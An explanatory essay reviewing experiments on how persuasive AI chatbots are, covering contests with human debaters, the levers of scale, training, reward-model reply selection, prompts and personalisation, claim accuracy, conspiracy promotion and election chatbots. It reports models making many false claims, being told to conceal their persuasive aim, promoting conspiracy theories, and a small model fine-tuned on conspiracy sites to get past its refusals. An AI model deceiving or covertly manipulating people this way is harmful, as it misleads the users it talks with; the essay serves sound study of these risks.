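AI and the human persuaders argued the same issues, with the same maximum number of turns and the same kind of audience, and AI won. It lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers also made speed and message length equal. Whether the contest was fair depends on which of these conditions should have been equal.

But even the contest without those limits was not quite neutral, because two of the rules slowed the humans down. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, or 34 words a minute including reading and thinking time, which is close to ordinary typing speed. They could not have sent much more text without typing faster, and the ban on pasting kept them from using answers prepared in advance. A real campaigner or salesperson who works by text can keep a file of good answers and send one in a second.

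Hackenburg and colleagues say they needed to ban pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but they acknowledge that the ban may have slowed the humans. A fairer test would let debaters write a library of answers beforehand, under supervision, and paste from it during the conversation. I expect this would narrow the gap, since the debaters had weeks to prepare and knew the ten issues. It probably would not close the gap, because prepared answers are written for typical objections, while the AI can write a long reply to whatever the person has just said.

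Some of the other rules favoured the humans. The debaters chose the issues, and the coached debaters could study their AI opponent's instructions and ask what it would have written. Tiredness does not explain the result either, because the human persuaders did not become less effective as they held more conversations.

### Which standards AI met

AI clearly met the layperson standard. It beat random laypeople by 8.2 percentage points, and it also beat people the researchers picked for their skill from more than a thousand.

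AI also met the expert standard, at least for private text conversations between strangers. It beat both debaters and canvassers at changing attitudes, and it beat the canvassers at eliciting small donations, by margins far larger than chance would explain. The limits matter, but this is still a result about experts, because both groups outperformed the ordinary participants.

Three people had higher raw scores than AI. After the statistical model pulled individual scores toward the average, no one's estimate exceeded AI's. It seems likely that few if any of the people tested could match AI, but their individual scores were too noisy to rule out an exception.

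AI fell far short of being able to persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. It moved the average person by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that shift disappeared within a year. Even when it asked people to give part of a £1 windfall to a children's charity, it raised the average gift by only 21p.

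## What makes a chatbot persuasive

An AI could beat champion debaters because of its size, its training in persuasion, good instructions, knowledge of its listener, or its ability to say more than a person can in the same time. Who can build a very persuasive chatbot depends partly on which of these matters most. Only the richest companies can if the main factor is size, but almost anyone can if a paragraph of instructions is enough.

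Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested all five explanations in three experiments, published in Science in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. (Kobi Hackenburg also led the later contests with experts.) The team had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the models, their training, their instructions and the information they were given about the participant, then used AI to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

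The table shows how much each factor increased the persuasive effect. The gains come from different comparisons, so they can't be added together.

| Lever | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Size | ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.6 pp |
| A company's own post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | Llama models with and without it | 2.3 pp |
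| Choosing replies with a reward model | companies' finished models with and without it | 0.6 pp |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | Llama models with and without this training | 0.3 pp (could be chance) |
| Instructions | information prompt against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 pp |
| Personalisation | with and without data about the participant | 0.4 pp |

Holding a conversation also made the models more persuasive. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, which moved them by 6.1 pp if GPT-4o had written it and 6.9 pp if GPT-4.5 had. Conversations with the same models moved participants by 2.9 and 3.6 pp more, respectively.

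A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the later contests with experts, about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades more slowly.

### Size

Researchers usually measure a model's size by the amount of computation used in its pre-training. Before the levers study, Hackenburg, Tappin and four colleagues compared single political messages from 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They found that persuasiveness increased by less and less as models grew. Size might matter more in conversation, where a model can answer objections.

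In the levers study, each tenfold increase in computation made models 1.59 percentage points (pp) more persuasive, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Returns therefore diminish, because each further 1.59 pp takes ten times as much computation as the last. The researchers also tested a curve, but it predicted the results no better than a constant gain per tenfold increase.

The fairest test of size used models that the team itself had trained for conversation, all in the same way. Among these, a tenfold increase was worth 1.83 pp. The largest had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, or 3.7 tenfold steps, so the predicted difference between them is

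3.7 × 1.83 ≈ 6.8 pp

Size therefore explains much of why large models persuade better than tiny ones, but much less of the difference among the top models. Among models that companies had already trained and released, a tenfold increase in computation added only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4o of March 2025 moved people by 11.8 pp, while xAI's Grok 3, which probably took about 12 times as much computation, moved them by 9.1 pp. Companies don't publish how much computation they use, so the researchers relied on outside estimates, and errors in those may have hidden some of the effect of size.

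If the trend continued, a model with 100 times the computation of the best models of early 2025 would add 3.2 percentage points to a starting effect of 10.6 points. That gain would be useful to a campaign but would not make a chatbot irresistible.

A more recent experiment gives little sign of rapid progress in persuasiveness. In July 2026, for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave the information prompt from the levers study to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose 60 issues on which chatbots had earlier moved people's opinions by 10 to 21 percentage points, and the new model moved them by 12.6. The comparison is rough because some of the earlier results were probably high by luck, conversations ended after six turns instead of ten, and there was no control group that chatted about something else.

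### Training a model to persuade

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI had changed something in post-training, but the researchers could not see what. The company may have made the model more persuasive while trying to improve something else.

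Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained models to persuade. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This made no clear difference to persuasiveness. One likely reason is that a conversation can change someone's mind a lot because that person is easy to persuade, and imitating the chatbot's messages doesn't make other people easier to persuade.

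Their other method used a reward model, a second AI that predicts how well a reply will work. The 2025 preprint of the levers study gives the procedure:

1. The team collected 56,283 conversations and recorded how far each participant moved.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict the participant's change of mind.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment.
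4. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model itself does not change. It writes the same kinds of replies as before, and the reward model filters them.

A poor judge gains little by choosing among drafts once, but the reward model chooses at every turn. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.2 with the true effects, as in the earlier example of ten drafts, and that those effects have a standard deviation of 1 pp. The highest of 12 scores is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so over seven turns the gain is

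7 × 1.63 × 0.2 × 1 ≈ 2.3 pp

This assumes that the gains from each turn add up. In the experiment, the reward model raised the Llama models' effect by 2.3 pp, from a baseline of 7.3 pp. It raised the effect of the companies' finished models by only 0.6 pp. The researchers suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. In the example, cutting the standard deviation to 0.3 pp would cut the gain to 0.7 pp.

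Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop. The reward model raised its persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on the largest models.

This conclusion needs qualifying because the small model wrote the replies but a specially trained GPT-4o, the reward model, chose them. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's computers. The training conversations also lasted about nine minutes each and totaled more than 8,000 hours. A small group might manage with a smaller reward model and less data, but the team did not test that. On the other hand, the chatbot might have been more persuasive if the reward model could also have chosen the strategy, rather than only choosing between replies to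 the same prompt.

A later French study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), reached the opposite result on imitation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues first trained a version of the same small Llama model on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive texts. They then trained it on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had moved readers further than the other. In an experiment with 835 Americans, training on the examples raised the change in attitude by 0.30 standard deviations, and training on the pairs added 0.03.

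The first gain may come partly from correcting faults introduced by earlier training, since a model that has just learned from conspiracy websites probably argues badly and good examples have more to fix than they did in the levers study. Participants also read finished texts and could not reply. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the pairs. GPT-4's texts persuaded people no better than neutral ones did, which suggests that it was hard for any model to show an effect in this experiment.

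### Instructions and personal data

The right prompt did as much for persuasion as the reward model did for the Llama models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried eight prompts. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and this produced an effect of 8.3 pp. The information prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, produced 10.6 pp. (Later work suggests that it helps only some models.)

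Other prompts used methods that had worked for human persuaders. In moral reframing, the persuader connects a position to the listener's own values, for example by defending a carbon tax to a conservative as loyalty to the countryside. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Both did worse than the prompt with no method. People may respond differently to sympathetic questions from a machine than from a person, so this result doesn't show that the methods are bad.

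The information prompt also told the model to hide its aim, and this secrecy seems to matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some of their 1,500 participants only that they were chatting with an AI, which made no difference. They told others that the chatbot had orders to change their opinion, and showed them those orders. This group moved by 6.3 points, about half as far as the rest, although the chatbot behaved the same way with everyone. So perhaps half of the messages' apparent skill depends on people not being shown the chatbot's purpose. The warning contained several pieces of information, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which of them worked. People may also start to ignore such warnings as they get used to them.

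Personalisation has attracted more worry than any other lever, at least since the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have targeted voters individually in 2016. In the levers study it added 0.43 pp, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, to an effect of 8.5 pp. The team tried three methods:

- putting the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons they gave for it, into the prompt;
- training the persuading model on conversations that came with such information and with facts such as age, education and party;
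- giving all of this to the reward model, so that it could choose replies for that participant.

None of them added more than 1 percentage point. The best evidence for a large benefit in live debates also became unclear after Salvi's team corrected its results on GPT-4.

Personalisation can help only to the extent that different arguments persuade different people. If the same argument for building more nuclear power stations works best on both students and pensioners, knowing a listener's age doesn't help a chatbot choose an argument. The small gain from personalisation suggests that people differ less in which arguments persuade them than many had assumed.

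But even the chatbots without personal data could adapt to what people said. If someone says she worries about nuclear waste, the model can address that worry, and knowing her age and party may add little. The experiment measured what extra data adds when the chatbot is already adapting to the person. It also did not test anything like Altman's idea of an AI that has read everything a person has ever written online. That much knowledge might help more, though the results so far give no particular reason to expect it.

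### Packing in facts

The information prompt works by getting more facts into the conversation. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then compared every combination of model, training, prompt and personal data in their experiments. They estimate that claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between these combinations, and 75% among the companies' models. They conclude that the other factors made chatbots more persuasive largely by increasing the amount of information they gave.

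This fits the prompts better than it fits the reward model. The reward model made Llama models 2.3 pp more persuasive, but they made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those claims would be worth

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 pp

or about 15% of the gain. The value of a claim may not be the same in both cases. Still, the reward model seems mostly to have found replies that were better in some way other than having more facts in them, and nobody has yet shown what that was.

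### Slowing the AI down

In the contests with expert persuaders, AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much of its lead depended on this speed and length by limiting both. The constrained AI took about 92 seconds per reply and wrote about 55 words, as the debaters had. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 5.5), and it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

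The table compares the three persuaders. The words per conversation are rough estimates because they are products of two averages. The debaters' number of claims is calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added 1.6 claims, or 54%.

| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 | 13.8 pp |
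| Constrained AI | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 | 9.7 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 280 | 4 to 5 | 9.7 pp |

Listeners noticed the loss of information most. They rated the constrained AI almost 12 points lower out of 100 both for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only six or seven points.

The test cannot isolate the effect of the claims, because the researchers changed speed and length together. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply might have bored people whatever the reply contained. Testing a slow AI that wrote long messages and a fast one that wrote short messages would help separate the effects of speed and length.

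Hackenburg and colleagues also compared claims with persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. They plotted the groups on a chart, with the average number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. A straight line through the points has an R² of 0.89. R² measures how much of the variation between the groups the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance around the line / total variance between groups)

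If the 13 effects had a standard deviation of 4 pp, predictions from the line would typically miss by about 1.3 pp (√0.11 × 4), which is a close fit for averages of whole groups. But averaging hides most of the differences between people, so it doesn't follow that claims explain 89% of why a particular person changes her mind.

The link between the number of claims and persuasion is also only a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make 5 claims or 35. The groups that made the most claims were also AIs and wrote the most words, and either difference might partly explain the link. Hackenburg and colleagues partly address this by showing that the line fits about equally well among human groups and among AI versions, and that the number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of words. But those two experiments included only four human groups, and so few points can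 fall close to a line by chance.

The debaters' tie with the constrained AI doesn't fit the line very well, because the AI made more than twice as many claims. When humans and AI were compared at the same number of claims, with the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive, though that could be chance (−0.1 to 3.0). Claim density can account for the unconstrained AI's lead, but each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive.

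Even if claims do cause persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data cannot separate:

- Each claim might add a little, as weights do on a scale.
- More claims might improve the chance of hitting on the one argument that a particular listener cares about.
- Listeners might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

The second explanation would produce diminishing returns. If each claim had a 5% chance of being the one that mattered, 12 claims would include it 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time, so tripling the number of claims would less than double the chance of success.

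Experiments could distinguish these explanations. If a single argument persuades each listener, researchers could ask listeners which one it was, show only that argument to similar people, and get most of the effect. If people treat length as a sign of strength, adding weak or irrelevant facts should make a message more persuasive, and people's views should shift even when they can't remember what they read. The answer also affects how we judge the persuasion, since people reason reasonably well when they find a consideration that matters to them, but not when they are merely impressed by a long list.

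Sounding certain does not seem to explain why AI is persuasive. In the contests with experts, AI used fewer words such as "completely" than the humans did, although the earlier quiz experiment had suggested that such words helped Claude beat paid laypeople.

### Better arguments or faster writing?

When limited to human speed and length, the best AI systems only tied with a few dozen debaters who had some coaching, even though the systems made more claims. This suggests that AI's advantage came from writing faster. Much of the gap might close if people could type 1,900 words in 15 minutes.

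But all language models write quickly, and they are not all equally persuasive. The smallest model in the levers study could fill a screen in seconds, yet models built with more computation did much better. Speed only helps a persuader who has something relevant to say, and a person who typed ten times faster would soon run out of facts. To use 37 claims well, a model has to recall facts about pensions or prisons, choose the ones that answer what the listener has just written, and state them clearly.

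Speed also can't explain the effect of single messages. GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 percentage points with 200 words that it could have written the day before. Matching coached champions at their own pace is itself an achievement, since most people could not do it.

The AI's arguments were probably about as good as an expert's, and it could make far more of them while the listener was still there. That made it more persuasive, but it does not show that it understood people more deeply. A further test would be to give the debaters more time instead of giving the AI less. If a team of debaters could spend an hour on each 300-word reply and then matched the unconstrained AI, its remaining advantage would be speed. If they still lost, the AI's arguments would have to draw on knowledge or understanding that the debaters lacked.

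The answer may also be different for behaviour. AI's lead over canvassers was largest in asking for donations, but the researchers did not test a constrained AI on that task.

### When the facts are false

A persuader who relies on factual claims can make false ones. In the levers study, an AI with web search checked the models' claims, and 81% counted as accurate. The AI's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

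The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | up 3.5 pp | down 12.5 pp |
| Reward model for Llama models | up 2.3 pp | down 2.2 pp |
| Imitation training for Llama models | no clear change | up 4.9 pp |

The information prompt also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Since the prompt produced more claims too, the number of false claims rose much more sharply than the error rate. At 25 claims per conversation, an error rate of 38% means nine or ten false claims.

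Larger models were more accurate when they had the same training, but a company's newest model was not always the most accurate. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

To see how persuasive chatbots could be with all these factors combined, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.4 points for the average chatbot version tested. People who had disagreed at the start shifted by 26.1 points. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

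False claims were probably a side effect of making many claims, not the reason the chatbots were more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Among versions that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive either. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of true ones that support its side.

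False claims did not seem to make models less persuasive either, so this is only mildly reassuring. In the contests with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of claims that were false. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Across the 13 groups, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, with an R² of 0.75. Participants apparently responded to statements that looked like facts, and they had little chance to check them during a 15-minute chat.

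### Talking people into conspiracy theories

A persuader can find true facts for either side of most political questions, but false conspiracy theories are harder to argue for because most of the evidence is against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale.

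| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the chatbot was not told to be accurate, it was on average no more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Participants rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative and less adversarial. Standard GPT-4o's safeguards made hardly any difference, because it promoted conspiracy theories almost as readily as the version without them. One participant put the chance that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour at 49% before the conversation and 99% after it.

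Arguing for the truth did produce large changes of belief more often. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The instruction to be accurate cut the chatbot's ability to promote these theories by about two thirds and left its ability to refute them roughly intact. Two things seem to have contributed about equally to the drop. In 15% of conversations, the model did not try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did try, it had about 64% of its former effect. That effect came mostly from true claims selected and arranged to give a false impression, which a fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time won't catch.

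Falsehoods probably help a persuader most when its conclusion is false, which would explain why this result differs from the levers study, in which more lying did not make a model more persuasive. Having to be accurate hurts a model that argues that the moon landing was a hoax far more than one that argues for higher taxes, which has plenty of true facts to choose from.

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence.

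| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote, so belief in them fell. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists being used this way, but the other three models show that capability alone does not produce this resistance. Of those three, the model that made up the most claims was the least persuasive, which is further evidence that lying more does not make a chatbot more persuasive.

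People were more careful in public than in private. Participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to post them. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for a theory, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was clearly more than chance.

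The false beliefs were also reversible. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the planes ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately afterwards, addressed each false claim and told people that the AI had misled them. Someone who hears the same claims from a chatbot at home would first have to find out that they were false.

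## How far political chatbots move voters

Voters have usually heard a lot about presidential candidates already, so they may be harder to move on that choice than on a policy they rarely think about. Campaigns still spend heavily on advertisements, and researchers know fairly well how much a single advertisement moves voters, so its effect is a useful benchmark for a political chatbot.

### What one advertisement does

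Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested advertisements during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they recruited a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote. The study included 59 experiments, 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

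On average, an advertisement moved its target's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction. The scale is four points long from end to end, so on a 0–100 scale this is

0.049 / 4 × 100 ≈ 1.2 points

Vote intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. (A later note, *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, corrects eight other errors and changes no conclusion.)

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on some people. Advertisements worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and whether they attacked a candidate or promoted one. They also worked about as well in closely contested states, where people see many more of them. The experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. If the fiftieth advertisement works as well as the first,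 a whole campaign could move voters much further than 1.2 points, but the researchers did not test that.

Advertisements about policies seem to be more persuasive than advertisements about candidates. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports an average effect of about 4.5 points for professionally made videos on policy issues. A chatbot arguing about a policy therefore has a higher benchmark to beat than one campaigning for a presidential candidate.

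### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in December 2025, reports tests of chatbots in three national elections. In the US experiment, according to the publisher's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), 2,306 Americans first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. They had told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge participants' views. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

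Each conversation had three rounds of messages, which took roughly six minutes according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The researchers later ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and one in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

The table shows how far people moved toward the chatbot's side on a 0–100 scale. The election figures come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, and cover only people who initially favoured the other side.

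| Vote | Participants | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| US president, chatbot for Harris | 2,306 (both US chatbots) | 3.9 points |
| US president, chatbot for Trump | (as above) | 1.5 points |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | about 10 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | about 500 | about 10 to 14 points |

Waldron describes the pro-Harris chatbot's effect, the larger of the two US results, as roughly four times that of traditional advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot's effect was 1.5 points, close to the 1.2 points for a single 2016 advertisement. In their Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the overall US effect at around 2 to 3 points, about twice that of an advertisement. These comparisons are rough, because the advertising experiments measured how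 much people liked a candidate, while the chatbot experiments measured which candidate they preferred.

It is unclear why the effects were so much larger outside the US presidential race. One plausible reason is that people had less settled opinions. Most Massachusetts voters had probably thought little about psychedelics, and neither Mark Carney in Canada nor Karol Nawrocki in Poland had won a public election before 2025. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits this explanation. But the advertising experiments don't support it. If anything, advertisements worked better in the 2016 general election than in the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates, though that difference could be due to chance.

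About a third of the US effect remained a month later. For the pro-Harris chatbot this would leave about 1.3 points, roughly the immediate effect of watching an advertisement. Advertising effects also fade quickly, so the chatbot's effect may remain larger.

#### Facts, and whose facts were wrong

Chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed the candidates' policies than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Vargiu and Nai report that the team also looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive.

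Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. An AI model did the fact-checking, but the researchers had validated it against professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of laypeople found the same gap.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, thinks the likely cause of the right-leaning chatbots' inaccuracy is that models reproduce patterns in their training data, and that right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments included only one right-leaning candidate per country, so it is hard to separate the effect of being on the right from the effect of defending these three people. The inaccuracy did not visibly help the chatbots persuade voters. In the United States,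 the pro-Trump chatbot, which Rand singled out for its inaccurate claims, was the less persuasive of the two.

### A rating, an intention and a vote

As in the bus example, a rating can move a long way without crossing the midpoint, so the number of people who change their voting intention depends on how many start near it. If Trump's supporters ranged evenly from 0 to 50 on a scale where 100 means certain to vote for Harris, a shift of 4 points would move 4/50, or 8%, of them past the midpoint. If 90% of them were below 40 and the rest ranged evenly from 40 to 50, the same shift would move only 4% past it.

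Rand told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, that about one in 25 US respondents changed their answer after talking with a chatbot when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten did. It is unclear how many would have changed their answer without the conversation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Both descriptions are fair. Most respondents did not switch, but a change of one in 25 across a whole electorate would decide many close elections.

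Rand also pointed out that changing someone's voting intention does not necessarily change their vote. The US conversations took place about two months before the election. If changed intentions faded at the same rate as changed ratings, the one in 25 whose intentions changed would fall to about one in 75 after a month, and the other side would have had a month to win those people back. Some of them would also stay at home on election day.

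Researchers can't see how an individual voted, but they can compare results between places. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements that were shown more than 1.1 million times, then compared the Democratic share of the vote across precincts, the small areas that report results separately. The effect was small, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. A campaign could test a chatbot the same way by promoting it only in randomly chosen precincts, but many residents would have to use it before any effect showed up in the results.

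### Chatbots against a campaign video

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with advertisements more directly, by testing both on the same people at the same time. The comparison was part of two experiments with 19,145 Americans, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, with an older model, had found no clear difference between chatbots and advertisements.

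In August 2025, one group of participants chatted with an AI that argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A second group watched a 30–60 second campaign video in which a person argued for the same policy, and a third watched a video unrelated to politics. Compared with the third group, the AI raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the campaign video by 13.5. The 6.8-point difference is much larger than chance would explain.

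These numbers look enormous next to the ones from the presidential election, partly because of how Chen and colleagues counted. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the main analysis recorded only whether they supported the policy at all. Suppose 20 people in 100 move one step, from neutral to mild agreement. One step is worth 25 points on a 0–100 scale, so the average rises by

20 × 25 / 100 = 5 points

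while the share of supporters rises by 20 percentage points. The same change can therefore look four times as large. This affects the video as much as the chatbots, so it doesn't explain the chatbots' lead, but it does mean that 20.3 can't be set beside the 10 points from Canada and Poland.

#### The missing minimum-wage video

The other issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the chatbots argued against it. The researchers had planned to compare the chatbots with a video here too, but a technical fault made the video appear as a blank page. They moved the people who had seen the blank page into the control group and used the estimate from their earlier study, where the video had moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points.

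The participants in the two studies were not quite alike, so the researchers reweighted the earlier result. To see how this works, suppose a video moves young people by 12 pp and older people by 4 pp. In a sample that is half young its average effect is 8 pp. In a sample that is only a quarter young, it would be

0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 pp

Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who were more common in the new study and estimated an effect of 5.9 percentage points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

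The immigration result is much better evidence than this comparison. The chatbots lead by 7.7 pp with this adjustment but by only 3.9 pp without it, so about half of the lead depends on the reweighting. That is a little surprising, because the two samples differed only slightly on the traits the researchers compared. The adjusted estimate also has half the margin of error of the original, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less certain. Reweighting also cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, or for changes in American politics between the two studies.

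#### What else differed

Even on immigration, a chatbot and a video differ in more than who made them. The typical conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant wrote 68. At 240 words a minute for reading and 40 for typing, this takes at least

614 / 240 + 68 / 40 ≈ 4.3 minutes

or between four and nine times as long as the video. The participant could also raise objections and get answers, which nobody can do with a video. In the levers study, conversations moved people about 3 pp further than a single message from the same model, so some of the lead probably comes from conversation itself rather than from AI. A human campaigner who texted with voters for four minutes might also beat the video.

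Another problem is that the control group watched a video or looked at a blank page, so it was a good match for the people who watched the campaign video but not for those who chatted. If a long conversation makes people feel they ought to concede something, that feeling counts as part of the chatbots' effect. An active control, as in the contests with experts, would have removed it from the estimate.

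A campaign deciding how to spend its money may not care about these differences, because it wants to know which tool moves people further once it has their attention. On immigration, that was the chatbots. The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether AI is a more skilled persuader than the people who made the video. The contests with debaters and canvassers are a better test of that, because the humans also persuaded by text and had the same limit on turns as the AI.

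### Which models did best, and with which instructions

In August, Chen and colleagues tested four models. In November 2025 they retested Grok 4 and added three newer models, without a human comparison. In this second round, the chatbots always argued against the participant's initial position. Half of the conversations used a plain prompt, with only an instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt from the levers study. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with the two issues combined.

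| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
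| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

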